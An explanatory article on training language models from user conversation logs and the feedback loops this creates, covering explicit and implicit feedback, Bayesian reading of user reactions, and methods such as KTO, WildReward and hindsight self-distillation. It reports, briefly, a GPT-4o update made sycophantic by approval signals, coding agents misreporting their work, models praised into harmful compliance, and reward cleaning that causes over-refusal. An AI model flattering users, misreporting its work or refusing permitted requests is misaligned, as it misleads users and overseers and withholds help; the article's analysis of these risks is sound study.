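# Training language models on user conversations and the feedback loops it creates

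## What an interaction log is and the ways it enters training

Training on user conversations means improving a language model with records of what people typed to earlier versions and how they reacted to the answers. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that run chatbots hold very large numbers of these records, which show what people want from a chatbot and where its answers fall short. Text from the internet mostly lacks this information. The old model also wrote half of every conversation and influenced what users typed next, so a company that trains on these records partly trains the new model on the old one's behavior. Researchers call this kind of cycle a feedback loop.

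An interaction log is the stored record of a conversation. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) define one interaction as a triple (x, y, o), where the context x is the conversation up to and including the latest request, y is the model's answer, and o is the user's next message. Products also record actions, so it makes sense to let o include those too, such as pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, copying the answer, or closing the window. Ratings are explicit feedback, while reactions that a company infers from behavior, such as rephrasing or leaving, are implicit feedback.

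In an invented example, a user asks for a Python function that sorts the rows of a sales file by date. The model's code crashes because it looks for a column named "date" and the file has "order_date". The user pastes in the error message and complains. The model corrects the code, and the user thanks it and says it works now. This conversation gives two triples. The first is the request, the broken code and the complaint. The second is the whole conversation up to that point, the corrected code and the thanks. Kleine Buening and colleagues drew about 50,000 such triples from 14,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They set aside about 6,000 other conversations in which the user never replied. To the company running the product, leaving without replying is a reaction, but a dataset built only from messages doesn't record it.

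### Basic training vocabulary

In pretraining, the first stage, developers have the model predict the next word in an enormous body of text and slightly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, after each guess. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence about a woman who turned some way other than left. The model's guesses at the next word are random at first and become plausible with training. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows one that correctly names the US president of 2006 but then goes on to write about executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

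In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on example answers written by people or other models. The model learns to reproduce these answers word by word.

A reward model is a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It usually learns from comparisons between answers. Training adjusts its score r so that 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) matches the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50 percent, and if a scores one point higher, it is about 73 percent.

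Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule π that assigns a probability to each possible answer in a given context. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that training pushes hard enough will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, and maximize the average of

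r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty for that answer is about 2.3β. The average logarithm of this ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one policy differs from another. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it change more to increase reward.

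### Six uses of one conversation

**A company can keep only the prompt** and discard the rest of the log. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a model trained largely on requests that customers had typed into a test page. OpenAI reused its methods for ChatGPT. The researchers kept at most 200 requests per user and filtered personal information out of the training set. About 40 paid contractors wrote answers to some requests and ranked the models' answers to others. The researchers used another 31,000 requests for reinforcement learning without human labels. The model being trained wrote the answers, and a reward model scored them.

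This use preserves what people ask for but loses their reactions to the answers. Contractors classed about 57 percent of the requests as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 percent as the classification and question answering that made up much of public research datasets. A model fine-tuned on some 13,000 prompts with contractors' answers did slightly better on customers' requests than models fine-tuned on about a million public examples, though the quality of the written answers may explain part of that. A contractor looking at the request for a sorting function has no sales file to run the code on and may well rank the broken version first. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to infer what users meant. The old model can also influence the prompt. If the company uses the complaint as its prompt, the context includes the broken code.

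**An example to imitate.** The company can fine-tune the next model on the corrected code, because the user was pleased with it, and drop the broken code. The next model then learns to imitate the whole answer, including its layout, tone and any fault the user missed. It isn't trained to avoid the broken version, and it sees nothing that the old model could not already produce. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) found that this kind of training can make a model worse. Their chatbot picked the right reply out of 20 candidates 30.3 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 19.3 percent when they added about 33,000 of its own replies as training examples, and to 22.7 percent when they kept only the replies that seemed to have satisfied the other person.

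That model was very small by today's standards, and imitation with a better filter is now routine. According to Lambert, DeepSeek built about 800,000 fine-tuning examples for its R1 model by sampling answers from an earlier version and keeping the good ones. The results depend heavily on whether the filter can recognize a good answer, and a polite "thanks" is only weak evidence of one.

The user's messages can also serve as training examples. This helped Hancock and colleagues with a chatbot that made small talk, in which both sides play the same role. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, point out that the method does not carry over directly to assistants, because people do not want an assistant to treat them as they treat it. A model that imitated the user in the coding example would learn to paste in error messages and complain.

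**The user's reactions can label the answers.** The complaint can mark the first version as bad, and the thanks can mark the second as good. Such labels can train a reward model or serve as the reward themselves. Unlike imitation, training on them can push a model away from an answer. But the "bad" label applies to the whole first version, when only the column name was wrong, and it discards the error message, which showed exactly where the fault was.

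An experiment by Shuster and colleagues gives some idea of how much is lost by training only on good-or-bad labels. Crowdworkers talked to a chatbot that gave good replies 33.2 percent of the time. Training on the labels raised this to 37.8 percent at best. Training instead on better replies that the crowdworkers suggested raised it to 40.3 percent, and training on corrections to the particular step that had failed, such as a poor search query, raised it to 42.0 percent. Combining the labels with the step corrections raised it to 47.0 percent, so the labels still helped when more detailed feedback was available.

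The company can turn the log into a **preference pair**, with the corrected code as preferred and the broken code as rejected. But the model wrote the corrected code after seeing the error message. If the company attaches both versions to the original request, the reward model learns to favor code that guesses "order_date" for a user who never mentioned that name, even though the guess is useful only to this user.

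A clean pair needs two answers to the same context. The product can show both and let the user choose, or the company can generate alternatives afterwards. OpenAI (2022) did the second for the original ChatGPT, picking messages from conversations that paid trainers had held with the chatbot, sampling alternatives and having trainers rank them. Even a clean pair gives information only about the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the preference formula unchanged, so if both versions of the code crash, the reward model learns which version people preferred but not that neither works.

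**A number in an A/B test.** In an A/B test, a company gives a new model to randomly chosen users and compares their behavior with that of users of the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. The test reduces the coding conversation to a few counts, which can mislead. The user sent an extra message because of the crash, so a crude measure of usage would count the failure as a gain. No text from the conversation reaches the next model, and the test does not show which answer needs changing.

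A log used only to compare models still helps decide which model everyone gets. That selection is a form of optimization, even though no gradient (the calculation that sets how each weight moves in training) is computed from the log. Suppose a team trains eight candidates and ships the one that users like best. If the candidates' true ratings follow a bell curve and the test measures them well, the winner will be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. It will also have whatever traits earned those ratings, whether accuracy or flattery. If the next eight candidates start from the winner, the gains can accumulate, as they do in selective breeding.

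Selecting among finished models shapes behavior less precisely than gradient training does. Picking one candidate out of eight conveys at most three bits per round, while a training run can draw on every logged answer. But the KL penalty gives no protection during selection, since it only restrains a policy during a training run. OpenAI has described making such a selection in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model because the users who tried it had reacted well, overriding testers who thought something felt off. It withdrew the update within days.

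**An evaluation case.** Finally, the company can keep the conversation out of training and use it as a test by giving each candidate model the request and the file, then checking whether the code runs. This preserves more of the log than a label does, because the error message shows what to check. The test doesn't train the next model directly, and it stops being fair once the same conversation enters training. To prevent such overlap, Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer's requests appeared in both the training and test data.

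Test cases from logs also tend to favor the model that people were using when they wrote them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that requests written for InstructGPT put its predecessor GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but they found much the same result when they repeated the comparison on requests written for GPT-3. Evaluation also affects which model is selected. The same team chose the final version of its supervised model by its reward-model score on held-out requests. The team trained the model for 16 passes over the data because both these scores and people's ratings kept improving, although the usual measure of error on held-out answers had started to worsen after one pass.

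### Paid annotation, memory and abuse monitoring

Paid annotation produces similar records. Annotators judge answers to other people's requests, following written instructions and usually after a screening test, whereas users judge answers to their own requests without instructions and know what they wanted. The two kinds of record can look alike in a dataset. The "users" in Hancock and colleagues' study, for example, were crowdworkers whom the researchers had told to chat naturally. Lambert writes that professional workforces currently generate the datasets for the most popular models, so the preferences used to train a chatbot may not all come from its users.

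A chatbot's memory of a user is separate from training. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 could turn a remark about a pet into the note "I have a black cat" and add it to the context for later replies to that person. This changes the input x but not the weights, so other people's answers stay the same. ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and model improvement.

Companies also keep conversations to look for abuse. OpenAI's *API data usage policies* announced that from 1 March 2023 the company would not train on API data unless customers opted in, but would still hold that data for up to 30 days to monitor misuse. The fact that a company keeps conversations is therefore poor evidence that it trains on them. But OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT, its consumer product, that it reviews conversations both to improve its systems and to check that the content complies with its policies.

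### Early systems that learned after deployment

The idea predates ChatGPT. In January 2019, Hancock and colleagues described a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated, from the other person's response to each of its replies, whether that person was satisfied. If so, it stored the person's response as an example to imitate. If not, it asked what it should have said instead, and the answer became a second kind of training data. The method helped more when ordinary data was scarce. Adding 60,000 examples of each kind raised accuracy from 30.3 to 39.7 percent for a chatbot that had started from 20,000 human exchanges, and from 44.7 to 46.3 percent for one that had started from 131,000. Retraining halfway through and collecting the remaining feedback with the updated model gave a small further gain, which fits the intuition that corrections are most useful when they address the current model's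 mistakes.

Meta tried the approach with the public in August 2022, when it put BlenderBot 3 on an open website for adults in the United States. Users could give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a thumbs down prompted a follow-up question. Meta called this continual learning, although it planned to retrain the model in large batches rather than update it during conversations. It had reason for caution, since hostile users had corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. In a benchmark where half the users were trolls, the error rate after standard training was 31 percent, compared with 4 percent when all users were helpful. Filtering that took account of each user's whole record lowered the 31 percent to 12 percent. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that a version fine-tuned on the public's conversations beat the original in human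 evaluations, although both versions still had problems in their conversations.

OpenAI released ChatGPT free of charge on 30 November 2022, saying it wanted "to get users' feedback". It had trained the first version on trainers' conversations and the older InstructGPT data, so users' conversations could only affect later versions. OpenAI openly said it would use them, in an FAQ entry that Penn (2023) read out in *You Ask, I Answer* in January 2023: "Will you use my conversations for training? Yes."

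### What companies said in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's account of May 2025 describes one route in unusual detail. The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is the labeling use described above. OpenAI considered this signal often useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. The 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states more generally that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation around it for training. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products by default. The page does not specify whether a given conversation becomes a prompt, an example or a label, and these uses differ considerably in what they pass on to the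 model.

The shortest cycle is at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In March 2026 it described collecting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version of its model, turning them into reward signals and releasing a new version about every five hours. This data is on-policy because the model being trained wrote the answers; logs from another model or an older one are off-policy. Cursor prefers real users to simulated ones because, it says, any simulation of a user introduces errors.

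## What a user's reaction says about an answer

Turning interactions into rewards, as Cursor does, only works if users' reactions are evidence of how good the answers are. Thanks, for example, are evidence of a good answer only if users give them more often after good answers than after bad ones. If users thank a model equally often after both, a company can't learn which answers were good by collecting more thanks.

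Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence is. Let p be the share of tasks at which the model succeeds, a the share of successes that users thank it for, and b the share of failures that they thank it for. The chance that a thanked answer was a success is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose users thank a model for 50 percent of its successes and 25 percent of its failures, no matter how often it succeeds. In 100 tasks, a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time gets thanks for 30 successes and 10 failures, so a thanked answer has a 75 percent chance of being a success. A model that succeeds 13 percent of the time gets thanks for about 6.5 successes and 22 failures, so the chance drops to 23 percent.

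The ratio a/b, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the reaction indicates success. Here it is 2, so thanks double the odds of success, whatever the odds were before. For a thanked answer from the weaker model to have a 90 percent chance of being a success, users would have to be 60 times as likely to thank a success as a failure. If a company fine-tunes on the weaker model's thanked answers, 77 percent of its examples will be failures, only slightly fewer than the 87 percent it would get without a filter.

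The absence of a reaction is also evidence, but often very weak evidence. In the example, an answer from the stronger model that gets no thanks still has a 50 percent chance of being a success. If users instead press thumbs up on 0.2 percent of good answers and 0.1 percent of bad ones, a thumbs up doubles the odds that an answer is good, but a missing one lowers them by only a tenth of a percent.

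### How reactions mislead

A user's reaction can carry almost no information about whether an answer succeeded. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of people rated conversations between AI agents and simulated users. The agent had failed at the task in 57.5 percent of the conversations the panel rated as satisfactory, compared with 57.3 percent of the whole sample. Real users might judge better, since the panel was judging other people's tasks from transcripts, but there are several reasons they might not.

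A polite reply doesn't always mean that the answer helped. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) classes messages to ChatGPT such as "Thank you and have a great day!" as a kind of social upkeep that often closes a successful exchange. But a user who gives up on a spreadsheet formula after four attempts may also type "no worries, thanks anyway", and a program that looks only for the word "thanks" will count both as successes.

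Silence is even harder to interpret, because a user who leaves with a working recipe and one who leaves in disgust can produce identical logs. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 points in WildChat conversations where the assistant proposed how to proceed. Users explicitly agreed to 7 percent of the proposals, went along with 41 percent without saying so, and did not take up 24 percent, so counting only explicit agreement would miss most of the agreement.

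Users also settle for less than they wanted. Someone who asks for a hotel under $150 and is offered one at $180 may write "ok, that'll do". In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, even though they rated the made-up answers as less accurate than genuine ones. They seem to have valued a definite answer. A model trained on such satisfaction ratings would learn to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

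Users sometimes react to the topic or their own mood rather than to the answer. A correct explanation of why an insurer may reject a claim can get a thumbs down from someone whose claim was just rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that heart reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations about bonding with the AI.

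Finally, users may approve of an outcome they cannot see. A customer might thank an agent that says it has canceled a flight, unaware that the booking is still there. In a simulation in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), customers' closing messages read as approval after 30 percent of failed airline tasks but only 6 percent of completed ones, so approval would be a sign that the task had failed. Factual errors can be just as hard to see. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 12 answers that contained factual claims and found errors in nine. Two users had picked the option with the most mistakes, while an expert on Italian comics questioned the model until it made something up.

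User reactions are more informative for coding agents, because users can run the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) compared messages from users whose agents had misreported their work with messages from a comparison sample. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of the messages in the misreporting cases and 18 percent of those in the comparison sample, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Excluding the messages in which users first challenged a report lowers the 40 percent to 31 percent. One user wrote that they had rebuilt the program, tried it with a new checkpoint and found it "broken still", which is much better evidence than a thumbs down. Yet about half the messages in the misreporting cases were neutral in tone.

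### Explicit and implicit feedback compared

Users rarely rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant rated 0.6 percent of about 36,000 turns. About 0.1 percent of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with a Chinese assistant made by Tencent, or 0.16 percent. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of users give thumbs ratings. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because they are shares of turns, messages, sessions and users respectively.

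Implicit feedback is far more common than explicit ratings. In the Tencent sample, Hong and colleagues also found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, more than 230 for every dislike. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect sentiment in developers' messages and found it in about 8 percent of turns, 13 times the share with ratings.

The extra volume brings more errors of interpretation. The program's tone labels matched human labels 75 percent of the time, and it initially mistook many pasted error messages for anger. Actions can be just as unclear. Hong and colleagues point out that a user may share an answer because it is good or to complain about it. They also found that over 83 percent of conversations ended right after a poor response to a complaint. Satisfied users leave too, so how useful this is as a warning sign depends on how many conversations end after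 a good response.

Implicit feedback also has its own biases. About 7 percent of the developers' turns were negative in tone and only 1 percent were positive, perhaps because a user has to explain a problem to get it fixed but gains nothing from praising a solution. A third of their conversations contained only one request, so they had no later message that could show a reaction.

Behavior that requires no typing could fill some of this gap. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers reading chatbot answers. A program that used these signals correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred in 64 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for one that used only the text and 50 percent for guessing. The gain is modest, and the answer a worker prefers may not be the correct one.

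More data helps only if the errors are random. Suppose 40 percent of users say thanks for a curt answer that works, and 50 percent say thanks for a friendly one that doesn't. If a company judges answers by how often users say thanks, the curt answer might come out ahead by luck with 20 users. With 10,000, the company will almost certainly conclude that the friendly answer is better.

### Translation ratings at eBay

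Users' ratings can be a poor measure of quality. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) collected 148,000 star ratings of product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Half of the 69,412 titles had five stars. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings had no correlation with the users' ratings (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1).

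The annotators barely agreed with one another either, so part of the problem was that short, ungrammatical titles are hard to rate. The researchers also could not tell what users had been rating. Shoppers see a photograph and a product along with the translated title, and may be annoyed about the purchase. Users gave one translated title for bean seeds a single star, while the annotators gave it 4.66.

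Kreutzer and colleagues then trained on the ratings. Their starting model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a reference. Using the stars as rewards gave 28.2, and so did randomly shuffled stars. Imitating only the five-star translations raised the score to about 34.4, but imitating a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2. The model improved because it saw eBay's translations, and the ratings added almost nothing.

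Searches gave a better signal. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, searched its listings and showed the titles in Spanish. The researchers kept the titles that shoppers clicked and rewarded the model for each word that matched the shopper's query. If someone searched for "candado" (lock), a title with that word received a higher reward than one with the synonym "cerradura". The share of matching words was 68 percent with this reward, compared with 63 percent for a model trained on the same titles without it. BLEU hardly changed, at 34.5 against 34.4.

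Kongsilp cites this study as evidence that implicit signals can be more useful than ratings, but the study supports that claim only in a narrow sense. Clicks determined which examples were used, but the reward came from words that shoppers had typed before they saw any translation. Those words were informative because they specified what the shopper wanted.

### Implicit feedback in chatbot conversations

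A chatbot user's next message can also specify what they wanted. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether this information helps in training, using two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, so its users are often testing a model rather than trying to get something done.

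The researchers read 109 conversations and labeled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, correcting a mistake, or asking for something the answer lacked. This definition of negative feedback is broad enough to include "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset of user feedback, so they probably overstate how common feedback is.

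Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label larger samples. On the fully labeled conversations, it chose correctly between praise, negative feedback and no feedback 55 percent of the time. Only about 30 percent of its negative labels matched the human labels.

They then looked at what came before the feedback. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of answers and were no more common before complaints, so they don't explain the negative feedback. Praise was more worrying, because the requests that preceded it were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and the researchers found users praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Some LMSYS users praised a model to coax it into further harmful answers. In WildChat, the requests that preceded praise scored 0.55 for creativity, against 0.24 for random requests, so a company that imitated praised answers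 would also be selecting for creative writing.

For training, Liu and colleagues concentrated on negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the original requests, either from scratch or after seeing the old answer and the user's complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. They tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people for the purpose, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are about five times as long. The results with WildChat data were as follows, with higher scores better:

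| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but, among the trained models, the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. With LMSYS data, using the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores and raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench. A simpler method, which made praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely, also gave mixed results and lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

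Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users state clearly what they want, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows their instructions less closely. In a further test that fits this explanation, a reward model given only the original WildChat request preferred the answer written with the complaint in view just 9 percent of the time. This is the "order_date" problem again, because the new answer uses information the user supplied only later. But even when the reward model was also given the complaint, it preferred the new answer only 44 percent of the time, so the rewritten answers may not have been very good.

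Labeling errors could explain that. If most messages marked as complaints were something else, such as new requests, GPT-4o-mini would often have been fixing faults that no one had pointed out. Shuster and colleagues had better results with corrections, but they had asked crowdworkers to provide them. So the experiment is good evidence against this method, but much weaker evidence against learning from what users write.

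### What logs can reveal about a user's bias

To apply Bayes' rule, a company needs to know a and b, the rates of thanks after success and after failure, but it cannot work them out from the thanks alone. In the first example, users thanked 40 percent of the stronger model's answers. Users would also thank 40 percent of the answers from a model that succeeds only 20 percent of the time if they thanked 60 percent of its successes and 35 percent of its failures. A thanked answer would then have a 30 percent chance of being a success, instead of 75 percent.

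A longer record of each user's choices does not necessarily help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses between options, each of which succeeds with some fixed probability μ. The user learns from experience but misperceives some results, seeing a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. To this user, an option appears to succeed with probability

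ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Biechy and colleagues prove that a biased user can produce the same pattern of choices as an unbiased user with better tools. For example, a user might notice every success but mistake half of all failures for successes. If this user's tools work 40 and 20 percent of the time, the user will choose between them exactly as an unbiased user would choose between tools that work 70 and 60 percent of the time. This holds over any length of time, provided the two users start with the same beliefs and use the same method to choose. Someone who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user is biased.

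The proof covers a fixed bias, but in confirmation bias, the more a user trusts an option, the more likely they are to dismiss its failures. Such a user can get stuck on a worse option forever, and it is an open question whether their choices alone would reveal the bias. The system can reveal it by making a trusted option fail repeatedly, since an unbiased user gives up on the option and a biased one stays. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two apart with high reliability. The test does not work for users whose only bias is to overlook successes, because they see failures as everyone else does.

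Biechy and colleagues do not recommend trying this on customers, because sixteen failures in a row would drive them away. They also argue for a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. They tested only simulated users and want any human trials to be low-stakes, with consenting participants.

In the simulations, however, an observer who saw the true results could identify the biased user, and companies can sometimes see real results too. A coding log may include test results, and an airline can look up whether a booking was canceled. By checking about 400 successes and 400 failures chosen at random, a company could estimate a and b to within about five percentage points. These estimates would be averages over all users, and the method works only where there is an outcome to check, which advice and creative writing often lack.

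## Methods for learning from logs

Even when a company knows how far to trust users' reactions, it still needs a way to update the model's weights from them. Training on a user's next message can teach the model more than training on a rating alone, but there are more ways to misinterpret a message.

### Single ratings and KTO

Preference training usually starts from pairs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy to minimize

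−log σ( β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)) ),

where a is the preferred answer, b is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls as training makes a more likely and b less likely than they were under the starting policy π₀. Both have to be answers to the same request x, and a thumbs rating comes with only one answer. If a company paired a liked answer to one request with a disliked answer to another, it would partly be comparing the requests.

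Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method that needs only single labels. The initials stand for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO the outcome is r = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the policy now gives. Training then maximizes the following values, in the form given by *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026):

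- λ₁ · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer
- λ₂ · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ can correct an imbalance between complaints and thank-yous. If a log holds ten complaints for every thank-you, the company can count each thank-you ten times as heavily as a complaint.

With β = 1, λ = 1 and z₀ = 0, every answer starts with a value of 0.5. The value rises to 0.75 when training has made a good answer three times as likely or a bad answer a third as likely. The curve flattens at both ends, so if a user gives a thumbs down to an answer that training has already made 20 times as likely, that label has less than a fifth of the effect it would have had at the start. This limits the harm from accidental clicks, but it also weakens the effect of a correct complaint about an answer that most users like.

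Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. KTO performed as well as DPO or better on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, and it still matched DPO with up to 90 percent fewer good examples, so training does not need pairs. However, the labels came from research datasets, and ratings in a live product can be much less reliable.

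Comparing answers in pairs also largely cancels out the effects of the topic and the user's mood, because both are the same for the two answers. KTO loses this advantage because it learns from single labels and treats each one as a judgment of the answer. If a customer gives a thumbs down to a correct explanation of why their insurance claim was rejected, KTO makes that explanation less likely. Researchers have since used KTO to test whether training on users' approval teaches a model to manipulate them.

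### Reward models from real conversations

KTO learns only from answers already in the log, while a reward model can also score new ones. Earlier work mostly turned complaints into preference pairs. WildFeedback, a dataset by Shi and colleagues, keeps roughly 3 percent of WildChat, choosing conversations in which users showed dissatisfaction, corrected the model or asked for a revision. It treats a rewritten answer as preferred and the original as rejected, which brings back the "order_date" problem.

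In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in WildChat without making preference pairs. They had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, classify 10,000 follow-up messages, of which it labeled 82 percent neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. Because praise was rare, they counted a relevant follow-up question as mild approval. They also relabeled about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because the same user had been positive about the same topic within two turns. They checked this second rule on only 20 cases, and it held in 18. The first rule is also open to doubt, since people also ask follow-up questions when an answer is unclear.

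Dropping the remaining neutral messages left 186,000 graded answers. The grades were 1 for explicit rejection, 2 when the user corrects an error, 3 for engagement and 4 for explicit satisfaction. The reward model estimates the probabilities that an answer's grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is 1 plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

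The results were good where users had most reason to complain. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which style and length point toward the wrong answer, the larger version chose correctly 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, an older general test, it scored 86.0, compared with 95.1 for the best of the eight. A reward model trained on meaningless labels would be right about half the time, so these scores are better evidence than eBay's star ratings that reactions carry information. Some of that information may have come from gpt-oss-120b's own opinion of the answers.

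Cleaning the labels had a surprisingly large effect. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 cases, 0.3 percent of the dataset, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. With the correction, the smaller version of the reward model gave the refusal the higher score for 90.4 percent of sensitive requests, up from 28.5 percent without it. Peng and colleagues stress this gain, but on harmless requests, the model gave the helpful answer the higher score only 72 percent of the time, down from 97 percent. A company that made this correction and trained a chatbot on the scores could make it refuse too much.

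Finally, they used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In the online version, the current policy generated eight answers to each request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a DPO pair. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. In the offline version, the policy generated four answers per request before training began, and the average rose only to 58.6. Peng and colleagues suspect that the fixed answers no longer matched the policy's output as it changed during training, though having fewer answers to choose from may also have contributed.

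### Hindsight self-distillation

In distillation, developers train one model (the "student") to match the probabilities that another (the "teacher") assigns to each token. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same model in both roles, but give only the teacher the user's next message.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. The researchers give the model the original request again, this time together with the objection and an instruction to let this future message guide the answer. The model doesn't write anything new. The researchers simply compute how likely it now finds each token of its old answer, and compare that with the probability before the objection:

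Aᵢ = log( π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of starting with "YES" rises from 80 to 88 percent. Its log-ratio is about +0.1, so training makes it slightly more likely. The probability of a comma after "YES" falls from 60 to 3 percent, so its log-ratio is −3.0 and training makes it much less likely. After the comma, "water" may be about as likely either way, in which case its log-ratio would be near zero. Because the probabilities at each position add up to one, making the comma less likely makes the model more likely to stop after "YES".

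A thumbs down would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct "YES". The log-ratios also filter out some irrelevant messages. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the values were close to zero throughout the email. When the user instead asked for the email to be rewritten in a formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative values.

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained two Qwen models from Alibaba and two Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI on their 50,000 interactions, which come from the WildFeedback part of WildChat. The table gives scores before and after training.

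| Model | AlpacaEval (general quality) | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
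| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

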